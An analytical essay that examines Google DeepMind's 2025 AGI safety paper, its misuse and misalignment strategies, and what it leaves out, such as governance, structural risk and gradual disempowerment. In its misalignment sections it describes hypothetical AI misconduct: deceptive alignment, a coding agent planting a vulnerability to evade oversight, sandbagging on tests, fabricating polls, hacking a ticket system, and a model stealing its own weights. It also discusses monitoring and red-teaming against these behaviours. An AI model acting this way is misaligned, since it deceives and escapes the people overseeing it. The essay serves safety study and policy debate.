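# Google DeepMind's 2025 AGI safety approach and what one developer's safeguards cannot secure

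## What Google DeepMind's 2025 approach proposes

In April 2025 Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models, published a plan for preventing catastrophic harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The 145-page paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan. Its 30 authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory. The plan consists of technical measures that a frontier developer, an organisation building AI at or near the highest level of capability, can apply to its own models. It leaves out governance, such as the standards and rules that would bind other developers too, although Shah and colleagues hope the paper will help build agreement on them. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which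 announced the paper, calls it "a starting point for vital conversations" with the rest of the industry.

### Severe harm and "Exceptional AGI"

The plan deals only with severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash falls below this threshold, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly. The permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. For cases in between, Shah and colleagues want society, rather than Google DeepMind, to decide what counts as severe.

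For most risks, Google DeepMind favours releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and tightening the safeguards afterwards. That does not work for the harms this approach covers, which are so severe that they must not happen even once. Google DeepMind cites the precedent of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. But acting early means acting on limited evidence, so some precautions will turn out to be useless or even counterproductive. Google DeepMind therefore proposes to work now on dangers whose causes it can already foresee, and to put off more speculative ones until there is more evidence.

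To make the discussion concrete, Shah and colleagues plan for AI that reaches Level 4 of a scale by Morris and colleagues on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the scale's five levels. Level 1 systems are about as good as an unskilled person. Level 2 systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, Level 3 systems reach the 90th, and Level 4 systems reach the 99th. Level 5 systems outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and Shah and colleagues rename it "Exceptional AGI".

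In a podcast interview, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, a co-author, explained what "skilled" means. Filan had objected that anyone who learns ten words of a rare language is already better at it than 99% of people. Albanie replied that the comparison is only with people who have the skill, which for juggling might mean people who can keep three balls in the air. This is a high bar by the standards of the field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, uses "AGI" for roughly median human ability. The plan does not cover superintelligence, which Shah and colleagues defer to later research because nobody yet knows what such a system could do.

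### Four risk areas

The authors sort risks by what drives them, since measures that stop a hostile person differ from measures that stop a hostile machine.

In misuse, the user is the adversary and intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A hacker might use one to attack critical infrastructure, or an amateur might use one to learn how to obtain and deploy a dangerous pathogen. Large attacks have usually required expertise and accomplices, and capable AI could substitute for both.

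In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that pass human scrutiny even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. Dragan and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which an AI system asked to book cinema tickets hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have taken.

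"Knowingly" here means only that the reason for the harmful output lies inside the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it. It does not require anything like conscious thought. A loan-screening model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, whether or not it can state the reason. The form of misalignment that most worries Shah and colleagues is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal of its own, recognises that its developers want something else, and deliberately works around them. They imagine a coding system that is rewarded for how many of its changes go into use and learns to pursue that number instead of good code. Once its developers trust it with more permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it put code into use without oversight.

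Mistakes involve no adversary, and the AI system does not know that its action will do damage, because the world is complicated. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Google DeepMind expects testing and other ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and sets them aside.

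Structural risks come from incentives, culture and the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. By definition, changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm. One example is humans gradually losing control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities. The paper also leaves these risks out, mainly because each needs its own response.

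The areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

### The two strategies

The strategy against misuse aims to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would use them to cause harm. The developer works out how an attacker could cause severe harm with a model's help, and sets a threshold at which that help would become significant. Tests then estimate how close the model is to the threshold. Testing whether an amateur could actually build a bioweapon would be unethical, so the tests use stand-ins, such as exam questions about synthesising a pathogen. A model that falls short of the threshold needs no special safeguards. If a model reaches it, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use for attempts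 to get round the refusals, and may restrict the dangerous capabilities to vetted users. The developer also needs to protect the model's weights, because a thief can often remove the refusals with a little extra training. A red team then tries to break the safeguards. Real attackers may try much harder than any red team, so the team would get advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. Google DeepMind applies this strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of published rules for testing and protecting its models. The paper also has a short section on societal readiness, which means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching vulnerable infrastructure quickly.

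Google DeepMind's approach has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developer intended. This requires telling good outputs from bad ones, which becomes difficult once the model is better at the task than the people checking it. Google DeepMind therefore proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge AI outputs. It plans to concentrate on debate, where two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work and a human judges. For example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract several thousand pages long, but they could quickly assess a few lines in which a second AI system claims to have found an error. The developer uses such judgements to train the model, and looks for unusual situations in which it might still misbehave so that the training covers those as well. The second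 line of defence is there in case the first fails. The developer treats the model as an insider it does not trust, limits what it can access and monitors what it does.

### Safety cases

Both strategies are meant to end in a safety case. Shah and colleagues take the term from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, where it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method comes from industries in which failures can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) mentions cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among its applications. Buhl and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a developer has to show that its system is safe enough, and under what conditions, rather than only that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests.

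In the simplest safety case, the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if a user, or the model itself, were trying to. In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought this argument might soon stop applying to misalignment, and a model that deliberately performs badly in tests would undermine it sooner. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would prevent such harm. The evidence comes from a red team, which plays hostile users to test the safeguards against misuse. To test those against misalignment, it plays the model and tries to get harmful outputs past the monitoring.

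Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge a gap in this reasoning. Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they know of no established way to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk. A safety case also applies only to one system in one setting, so even a very good one provides no evidence about another developer's model.

### Assumptions about how AI will develop

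The plan rests on five assumptions. One is that current methods, which combine learning with ever more computing power, will continue to produce the leading systems. Another is that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. The other three concern how much time there will be to react. The misuse strategy also assumes that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralised developers.

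Google DeepMind's 2025 paper describes the arrival date of powerful AI as highly uncertain, but considers it plausible that such AI will be developed by 2030. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Because there may be little time, the paper focuses on safeguards that developers could add at short notice to the way they already build AI, and leaves out slower, more fundamental research.

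Shah and colleagues also think that AI research may accelerate as AI systems do more of it. They base this partly on a simple growth model, in which λ is how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed, software improves at an ever faster rate when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and at a slowing rate when r is below 1. The estimates they cite put r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates acceleration by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by ignoring growth in the number of computers. They conclude only that runaway acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

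The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development, chiefly computing power and research effort. If so, a developer can try its safeguards on each generation of models and correct them before the next, without having to prepare for arbitrarily powerful systems all at once. The supporting evidence is reasonable but imprecise. According to one study cited in the paper, forecasts of overall benchmark scores for models trained with ten times the computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points, and scores on individual tasks are harder to predict.

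Even if capabilities grow continuously with inputs, they could grow very quickly in calendar time if AI systems take over the research and rapidly multiply the effort going into it. Filan asked what would happen if developers needed new safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work at that pace. He said that if the developer could not become confident enough in this arrangement, that is the kind of thing that would stop progress.

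### A research agenda

The paper calls the approach a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution", and several parts of it did not yet work when it was written. Researchers had no reliable way to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could one day expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, but it could not yet do so. Results for debate were mixed. In one experiment, training models to debate improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. In another, when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge, a weaker AI model, directly. Albanie told Filan that one purpose of writing the approach down was to expose it to criticism from inside and outside the company.

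## What the paper leaves out, and its reasons

Google DeepMind's plan leaves out four kinds of problem, each for a different reason. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should handle them. They put off some dangers, such as superintelligence, until there is more evidence. They leave out governance because it needs the rest of society, and structural risks because each one needs its own response and often new institutions.

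The plan loses little by leaving out mistakes if engineers really can handle them. The omission of governance matters more, because the paper describes governance as at least as important as the technical work.

### Mistakes

Shah and colleagues count harm that an AI system causes unknowingly as a mistake only if it comes from a short series of outputs. This excludes harms that build up slowly as society changes. In one present-day example of a mistake, an AI system took a joke seriously and suggested putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick.

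Mistakes become more dangerous when AI systems act instead of only giving advice. Medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. A system can also make mistakes when it splits a large task into parts and works on one part without knowing what the whole is for. Shah and colleagues compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which upper management did not take concerns from lower down seriously enough.

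Google DeepMind's researchers still think that a mistake alone is unlikely to cause severe harm. Where an attack is plausible, defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop a mistake. Where it isn't, the methods that industries already use to prevent accidents should work for AI too. One is to keep AI out of decisions with extreme stakes, as the leaders of the US and China have affirmed for the use of nuclear weapons. Another is to check each action before it takes effect, as engineers did with an AI system that cooled data centres. Developers can also release a system in stages, as they do with self-driving cars.

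The paper identifies two main exceptions. One is that an AI system doing research might invent something catastrophic without realising it. The paper's example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. If scientists had not already warned about mirror life, an AI system might have created it unaware of the danger. The other is military use, where competition could push a country to deploy AI despite the risks.

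The military exception is awkward for the argument because it implies that ordinary safety engineering works only when nobody has a strong reason to skip it. Companies can have such reasons too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

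### Risks put off until there is more evidence

Shah and colleagues defer risks that would require capabilities not yet on the horizon. Later evidence may show that a worry was unfounded, or what kind of safeguard would work. Waiting is reasonable only if developers see the danger coming, so the plan depends heavily on AI capabilities growing fairly smoothly.

The paper defers the risk of goal drift. A model that reasons at length while in use might change how it understands the world, and its goals might change as a result. The safeguards its developers trained into it could then stop working. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers thought models were too poor at learning new things on the spot for this to be a near-term problem. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. They recommended that developers keep monitoring how well models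 learn on the spot.

That evidence is now out of date. In spring 2025 models scored only a few per cent on the second version of the test, but scores have since risen greatly. This removes one of the reasons for putting the problem off, although solving puzzles does not show that a model's goals will drift.

Shah and colleagues plan for one form of self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research by doing the kind of work human researchers do, but they defer planning for systems that might edit their own weights.

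For superintelligence, the authors hope that AI systems will by then do most of the safety research. Each generation of aligned systems would help to align the next better than people could, a process they call bootstrapping. This is possible only if their first line of defence against misalignment, training a model with the intended goals, succeeds. The second line, monitoring and access limits, exists because the first might fail. It might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it would not make the model try its best to align its successor, so the long-term hope still depends on the first line.

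*Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, who called the plan an "admirable effort" but said that "much more is needed". He argued that AGI could rapidly improve itself and vastly surpass human ability, and that people are far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them. If he is right, the danger that Google DeepMind defers may arise soon after the ones it plans for.

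Nolan also reports a different complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who said the concept of AGI was too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. A Google spokesperson replied that the approach could apply to more than one definition. That is a fair answer for safeguards such as monitoring, which do not depend on what counts as AGI, but it is less helpful for deciding which risks to defer, because that decision depends on which capabilities developers expect next.

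### Governance

In the paper's extended abstract, Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and say that effective governance should complement them. They especially want broad agreement on standards and best practices, so that competition does not lead developers to cut back on safety. They repeat the phrase in the Limitations passage at the end of the abstract and add that governance is "equally if not more important". They also note there that one developer's safeguards against misuse do little if an attacker can switch to a less secure model.

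In the Introduction, the authors warn that race dynamics, the competition that rewards developers for cutting safety effort to be first, "can render unilateral actions ineffective". They then set aside "governance issues that require wider societal engagement" because the paper is about Google DeepMind's own approach.

The company did express views on the subject elsewhere. On the day the paper came out, Dragan and colleagues said that a coordinated international approach to governance was critical, and that Google DeepMind was developing best practices with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Shane Legg went further and said that the technology "can and should be regulated".

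In the paper's Introduction, Shah and colleagues warn that premature regulation often backfires, and they cite research on airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. They make an exception for severe harm, where waiting for accidents is not an option. But because governance is outside the paper's scope, they do not say what rules this exception would justify.

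### Structural risks

The term "structural risk" is older than the paper. In 2019, most discussions of AI divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before a harm, when someone misuses the technology or a system malfunctions. They wanted analysts to look further back, at the incentives and circumstances that made the harm likely. Allan Dafoe later co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 paper.

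To explain the idea, the two used the railways of Europe before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and all at once, or not at all. Historians still debate a prominent interpretation that this helped start the war and made it larger. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. AI could have similar effects on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI systems.

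Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in such cases, changing what one person or organisation does would leave the risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. They conclude that many risks need a coordinated response, which is hardest to arrange between countries because no authority stands above them. Countries would have to agree on the problem and on what the limits should be, and be able to detect and punish violations. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as one example of countries cooperating on such a problem.

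Shah and colleagues use the same test when they first define structural risks, as harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented. Later they describe these risks differently, as unintended harms whose causes develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to respond, at least in principle. In an earlier comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the lead author, wrote that "accident" can imply that somebody failed to deal with a problem, as when people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" suggested to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

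In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated structure as a way of looking at every risk, including ones that at first seem to be accidents, such as the Uber crash. The 2025 paper treats it as one of four risk areas, so the plan can set it aside. The authors acknowledge that the areas overlap, but competitive pressure can cause misuse and mistakes as well as structural harms, and a plan that leaves structure out barely addresses that pressure.

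The paper's examples vary widely, and Shah and colleagues say that some may not count as severe harm. AI companions might distract people from real relationships, and people might lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. Surveillance could make dictatorships more stable. If everyone relied on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, society's values might stop developing. AI systems might be conscious, which would raise the question of how people should treat them. It is hard to imagine one technical measure that would deal with all of these problems. Shah and colleagues add that deciding what counts as a solution may require political debate.

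The paper's first definition of structural harm excludes any harm that a change to one company's model would have prevented. One developer's safeguards therefore cannot be enough to prevent a structural harm. This is true by definition, so it does not show whether any particular danger is structural.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most serious example is a gradual loss of human control, for which the paper cites *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the world without any AI system rebelling. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because they need people to function. If AI made people unnecessary, people would lose that protection.

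In the United States, for example, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would no longer give people this influence. People could similarly lose influence over governments, which now depend on citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments do not need to tax their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

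This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI systems make faster decisions. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Attempts to fix one part of the problem may make another part worse. For instance, if a state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

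Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can happen even while each AI system follows its instructions, and that methods for aligning individual systems are therefore "not sufficient". Even if every model Google DeepMind released were perfectly aligned and impossible to misuse, companies would still have reasons to replace workers with those models, and might do so sooner because they could trust them with more decisions. If Google DeepMind refused to sell to these companies, they could buy from another developer. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems to be structural in the paper's sense.

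It is unclear how likely this gradual loss of human power is. The case for it is an argument about incentives, whereas labour's share of the US economy has stayed remarkably stable through more than a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones, while AI may be able to do nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If mass unemployment led to a political backlash that slowed AI down, for example, the process might stop partway.

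It is also doubtful that slow harms leave plenty of time to respond. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might have decades to act, but they gradually lose the means they would use to correct the problem, such as strikes, votes and protests.

Most of the possible remedies lie outside AI companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how several AI catastrophes might unfold, places much of the work in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on the revenue they generate. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, and much less effective unless widely adopted. If only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect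 their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Developers could still help. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other things, testing how well frontier models can influence people emotionally, monitoring more closely how released models influence their users, and developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests in dealings too fast for people to follow. A developer could start on all of these alone. This would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, but one developer's safeguards are not enough to prevent misuse either, and the plan covers those in detail.

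### What alignment research could contribute

Shah and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They say that much of their technical work will also be useful against structural risks, because methods for training a model towards any chosen target would let governments regulate models even where the rules are hard to state precisely. For instance, a legislature might want AI companions not to make their users emotionally dependent. No one can write a simple test for that, and developers could not comply with such a law if they did not know how to train for it.

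This is a good reason to do alignment research, but the research helps only once someone has made the rule. Until then, a developer can use the same methods to train for whatever its customers will pay for. Rules about individual models may also miss the problem, because a thousand companies could each compete using a perfectly obedient AI system and still produce a result nobody wanted. Some researchers use the term "multi-multi alignment" for making many AI systems serve many people with different interests, and Shah and colleagues classify most harms from failing at this as structural.

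### Google DeepMind's later work on many agents

Shah and colleagues foresaw one way that interactions between systems could undermine their plan. Their misuse strategy assumes that dangerous capabilities belong to a model that one developer controls. But those capabilities might instead come from many components working together, each easy to copy. Safeguards on one component would then be useless, since an attacker could rebuild it without them.

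Other Google DeepMind researchers took up this kind of problem later in 2025. *Virtual Agent Economies*, led by Nenad Tomašev, discusses markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such a market could be more or less closed off from the human economy, but a completely closed one would be useless. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too many for people to supervise in real time, so guardrails need to be in place beforehand, backed by both law and technology.

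In December, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distributional AGI Safety* what would happen if AGI first appeared as a network of less capable agents instead of a single model. Sébastien Krier worked on both this paper and the April one. The paper calls the idea "patchwork AGI" and illustrates it with a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes it up. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. A network like this might reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, because developers normally test one system at a time.

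Their proposal has four layers of defence. The first is the design of the market. Agents would work in a controlled environment, and a person would approve actions that affect the outside world. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. It might also have to put down a deposit before taking on important tasks, and would lose the money if it behaved maliciously. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous, as they do on stock exchanges. The second layer sets minimum safety standards for each agent. The third is monitoring, including for groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable together. The last is outside rules, such as legal liability, insurance and international agreements.

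Tomašev and colleagues even think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could watch the transactions between agents instead of trying to understand what goes on inside one model.

The paper by Tomašev and colleagues fills part of this gap with a detailed account of how groups of agents could become dangerous, which the April paper lacked. But they describe their paper as a call to action and say that many of its measures are not yet fully developed. Most of the measures would also need cooperation from people outside Google DeepMind. Careful safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could drive safer ones out of the market. The paper's proposed remedy is a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for, which works only if customers care about safety. Someone would have to run the central infrastructure,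 and whoever gained control of it could switch off the safeguards. International agreements would have to deny misaligned agents a safe haven.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a later proposal for governing economies of AI agents, takes up two of these concerns. It stresses that agents may behave badly as a group even if each one is made to follow its own rules. One of its stated aims, not yet achieved, is a certification system that does not disadvantage participants who comply.

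Gradual disempowerment remains largely unaddressed. The safeguards in *Distributional AGI Safety* should stop agents from colluding, crashing the market or seizing power, but they would not stop employers from replacing people with well-behaved agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature economy of agents in which people mainly coordinate and check the work, which is close to the starting point of the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

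### Did Google DeepMind draw the line in the right place?

The main argument for leaving these problems out is that different organisations should do different jobs. Google DeepMind can train its own models and protect their weights, but it has no authority over its rivals and would have an obvious conflict of interest in writing their rules. Its researchers are also not the right people to decide how a country should tax AI companies. They said plainly which problems they were leaving to others, which makes it easier for others to take those problems up.

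Clark, who co-founded the rival developer Anthropic, commended Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment in issue 407 of *Import AI*, his newsletter about AI research. He asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a paper on the long-term problems of its cars and listing "car as an adversary" among them. He also found the plan much like those of other frontier developers, which combine many imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The question of where a company's responsibility ends therefore applies to those developers too.

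But the division of labour does not fully explain what the paper leaves out. If it left out everything that a developer cannot achieve alone, it would have to leave out misuse too, because according to the paper, safeguards against misuse meaningfully reduce the risk only if all frontier developers adopt them. The paper covers technical measures and leaves out most others, including some that Google could take without anyone's agreement. An international standard requires wider societal engagement, but Google can decide without it how fast to build more capable models, when to release them and which laws to support.

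Google's public statements also affect the rules it will face. Axios reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". About two months later, Legg called for regulation. The two statements are compatible, but they give governments different impressions of how urgent the problem is. Kulveit and colleagues list AI companies' incentive to oppose some forms of regulation among the pressures that could lead to disempowerment. A plan that covered the company's own conduct could have specified which rules Google would support.

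Google DeepMind could answer that slowing down unilaterally would achieve little if a less careful developer went ahead. That may be true, but it isn't a sufficient reason to leave the company's pace out of the plan, because the paper recommends safeguards against misuse even though they too could achieve little if other developers don't adopt them.

A more suspicious objection is that an AI company will never publish a safety plan that calls for slowing down. The paper gives this some support. Shah and colleagues count slower development among the drawbacks of safeguards against misuse. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities first and accept these drawbacks only when the risk justifies them. But under their plan, a model without a convincing safety case should not go into use. Albanie told Filan in an interview that a lack of confidence in AI-run safety research was the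 kind of thing that would stop progress, though that remark does not commit the company to stopping. Dragan and colleagues mention an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, that recommends safety measures, and a second council that reviews projects. They do not say when either would advise holding a model back.

The paper's reasons may still be good, since an assumption can be convenient for a company and also true. But that convenience makes the plan weak evidence of what Google would do if safety required an expensive delay.

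The word "structural" can also make a company's choices look like nobody's fault. In the discussion where Rohin Shah explained the term, another commenter brought up negligence, meaning unintended harm that someone should have taken more care to avoid. A developer that rushes out a model because its competitors are close behind is still making a decision, even though it is under structural pressure.

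Finally, one kind of harm does not fit the four areas well. Someone might ask an AI assistant for advice on every decision, get good advice, and slowly lose the ability to decide anything alone. This is not misuse, because the user has no harmful intent. It is hard to call the assistant misaligned, because it does what its developer wanted. Shah and colleagues do count it as misalignment when an AI city planner fabricates polls to get its own plan adopted, but this assistant has deceived nobody. There is also no short series of outputs that would count as a mistake.

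The paper would probably treat this case as structural, since its examples of structural risk include AI companions that draw people away from real relationships. The case fits the description of structural risks as slow harms that nobody intends, but not the other definition, under which changing one system could not have prevented the harm. The assistant's developer could train it to ask what the user thinks before giving an opinion, or to leave some decisions to the user. One person's loss of independence is not a severe harm, but the same loss across a large part of the population might be. In that case, the plan would leave out a severe harm that a developer could reduce by changing its own product.

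## Misuse: an attacker can switch to a less protected model

Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse can protect only Google's own models. If other developers do not adopt similar safeguards, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker "can switch to using the less secure AI system". This argument rests on three premises:

1. More than one developer has a model with the dangerous capability.
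2. At least one of those developers protects its model poorly.
3. Attackers can find the poorly protected model, get access to it, and use it about as well as they could have used the others.

If all three premises are true, one company's safeguards mostly change which model an attacker uses. In April 2025 this argument was a forecast, at least for severe harm. Shah and colleagues wrote at the time that early evidence suggested no existing frontier model meaningfully helped anyone cause harm on that scale. Models have since become far more capable, and by December 2026 there was evidence about each premise.

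### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two unusual kinds of shared benefit. One is a weakest-link good, which he illustrated with a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so the resident who builds the lowest section determines how safe everyone is. In the other, a best-shot good, the largest contribution determines the outcome, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at a single incoming missile and one hit is enough.

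Applying Hirshleifer's categories to AI is an interpretation, since he was not writing about AI. Inventing a safeguard looks like a best-shot good, because once one developer publishes a method that works, others can copy it. Using the safeguard looks more like a weakest-link good. Google DeepMind could therefore do much more for safety by publishing its research than by protecting its own models.

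How well the second comparison fits depends on how attackers choose a model. Suppose that three developers have equally capable models. An attacker has a 20% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 2% chance with a protected one. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the attacker's choice matters:

| Developers with safeguards | Attacker picks the least protected model | Attacker picks at random |
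|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 20% | 14% |
| Two | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 2% | 2% |

Each developer that adopts safeguards cuts the risk by six percentage points, whatever the others do, if attackers pick a model at random. But if attackers look for the least protected model, the risk doesn't fall until all three developers have adopted safeguards.

Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Some will use whichever model they already know, so a popular developer's safeguards are more useful. If 60% of attackers would use the first developer's model out of habit, that developer could cut the average risk from 20% to 9.2% on its own.

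The models may also differ in ability. Suppose the third model is weaker and gives an attacker only an 8% chance of success even without safeguards. Once the first two developers adopt safeguards, the risk falls to 8%, even if the third never does. A developer that neglects safeguards therefore matters most when its model is nearly as good as the best.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods because nobody on the island can rely on a neighbour's high wall, so everyone has a reason to keep up with the rest. AI developers have less reason to keep up. A developer that skips safeguards bears only a small part of the harm an attacker does with its model, while an islander who neglects the wall floods their own land. The third developer in the example could cut the risk from 20% to 2%, but it would pay the whole cost and most of the benefit would go to other people.

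### How attackers choose a model

Ordinary users can switch models easily. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3.1 Pro online, and the programmer Simon Willison tried it the same day with a general-purpose tool he already had (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). He only had to give the tool a different address and model name, because Moonshot's service accepts requests in the same format as the service of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The model cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

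An attacker who starts with a well-protected model also quickly finds that it will not help, and can try another. Many attackers who first choose a model at random will therefore end up with the least protected one if they keep trying.

Running a private copy of a large model is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is far more than a personal computer has, so most people would have to rent time on a copy that a company runs. That company could monitor its customers, but Moonshot cannot make it do so once the weights are public.

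The best evidence on what attackers use comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against hacking. In November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which gives advice on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out attacks and were originally intended for security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen this rise since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attacks had also become cheaper. The agency attributed this largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software send requests to a model, and the resellers sell this access without permission.

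This supports the switching argument, since at least some attackers use models whose developers cannot monitor or block them. But the NCSC did not say how many attackers use open models and how many go through resellers. The resale trade suggests that some attackers still want closed models, either because those models are better or because resold access is cheap. For those attackers, a closed developer's safeguards still matter, but resellers make one safeguard harder to apply. Albanie told Filan that developers can use a customer's history in the outside world as evidence of the customer's intent. If the customer buys through a reseller, the developer may not know who the customer is.

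The NCSC's evidence also has little bearing on severe harm. The agency stressed that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools their AI agents used gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI added speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. We can reasonably expect that attackers who choose cheap open models for ordinary crime would also choose them for something worse if the models were good enough, but so far this is only an inference.

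### When the model is not what holds attackers back

An attacker also needs skills, materials and time, which a model may not supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

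This result counts against the first premise more than the third. The trial did not test whether people can switch between models. It suggests that these novices would not yet have gained much by switching, because laboratory work was difficult whichever model they used. Safeguards would not have reduced the risk from this source much either, since it was already low.

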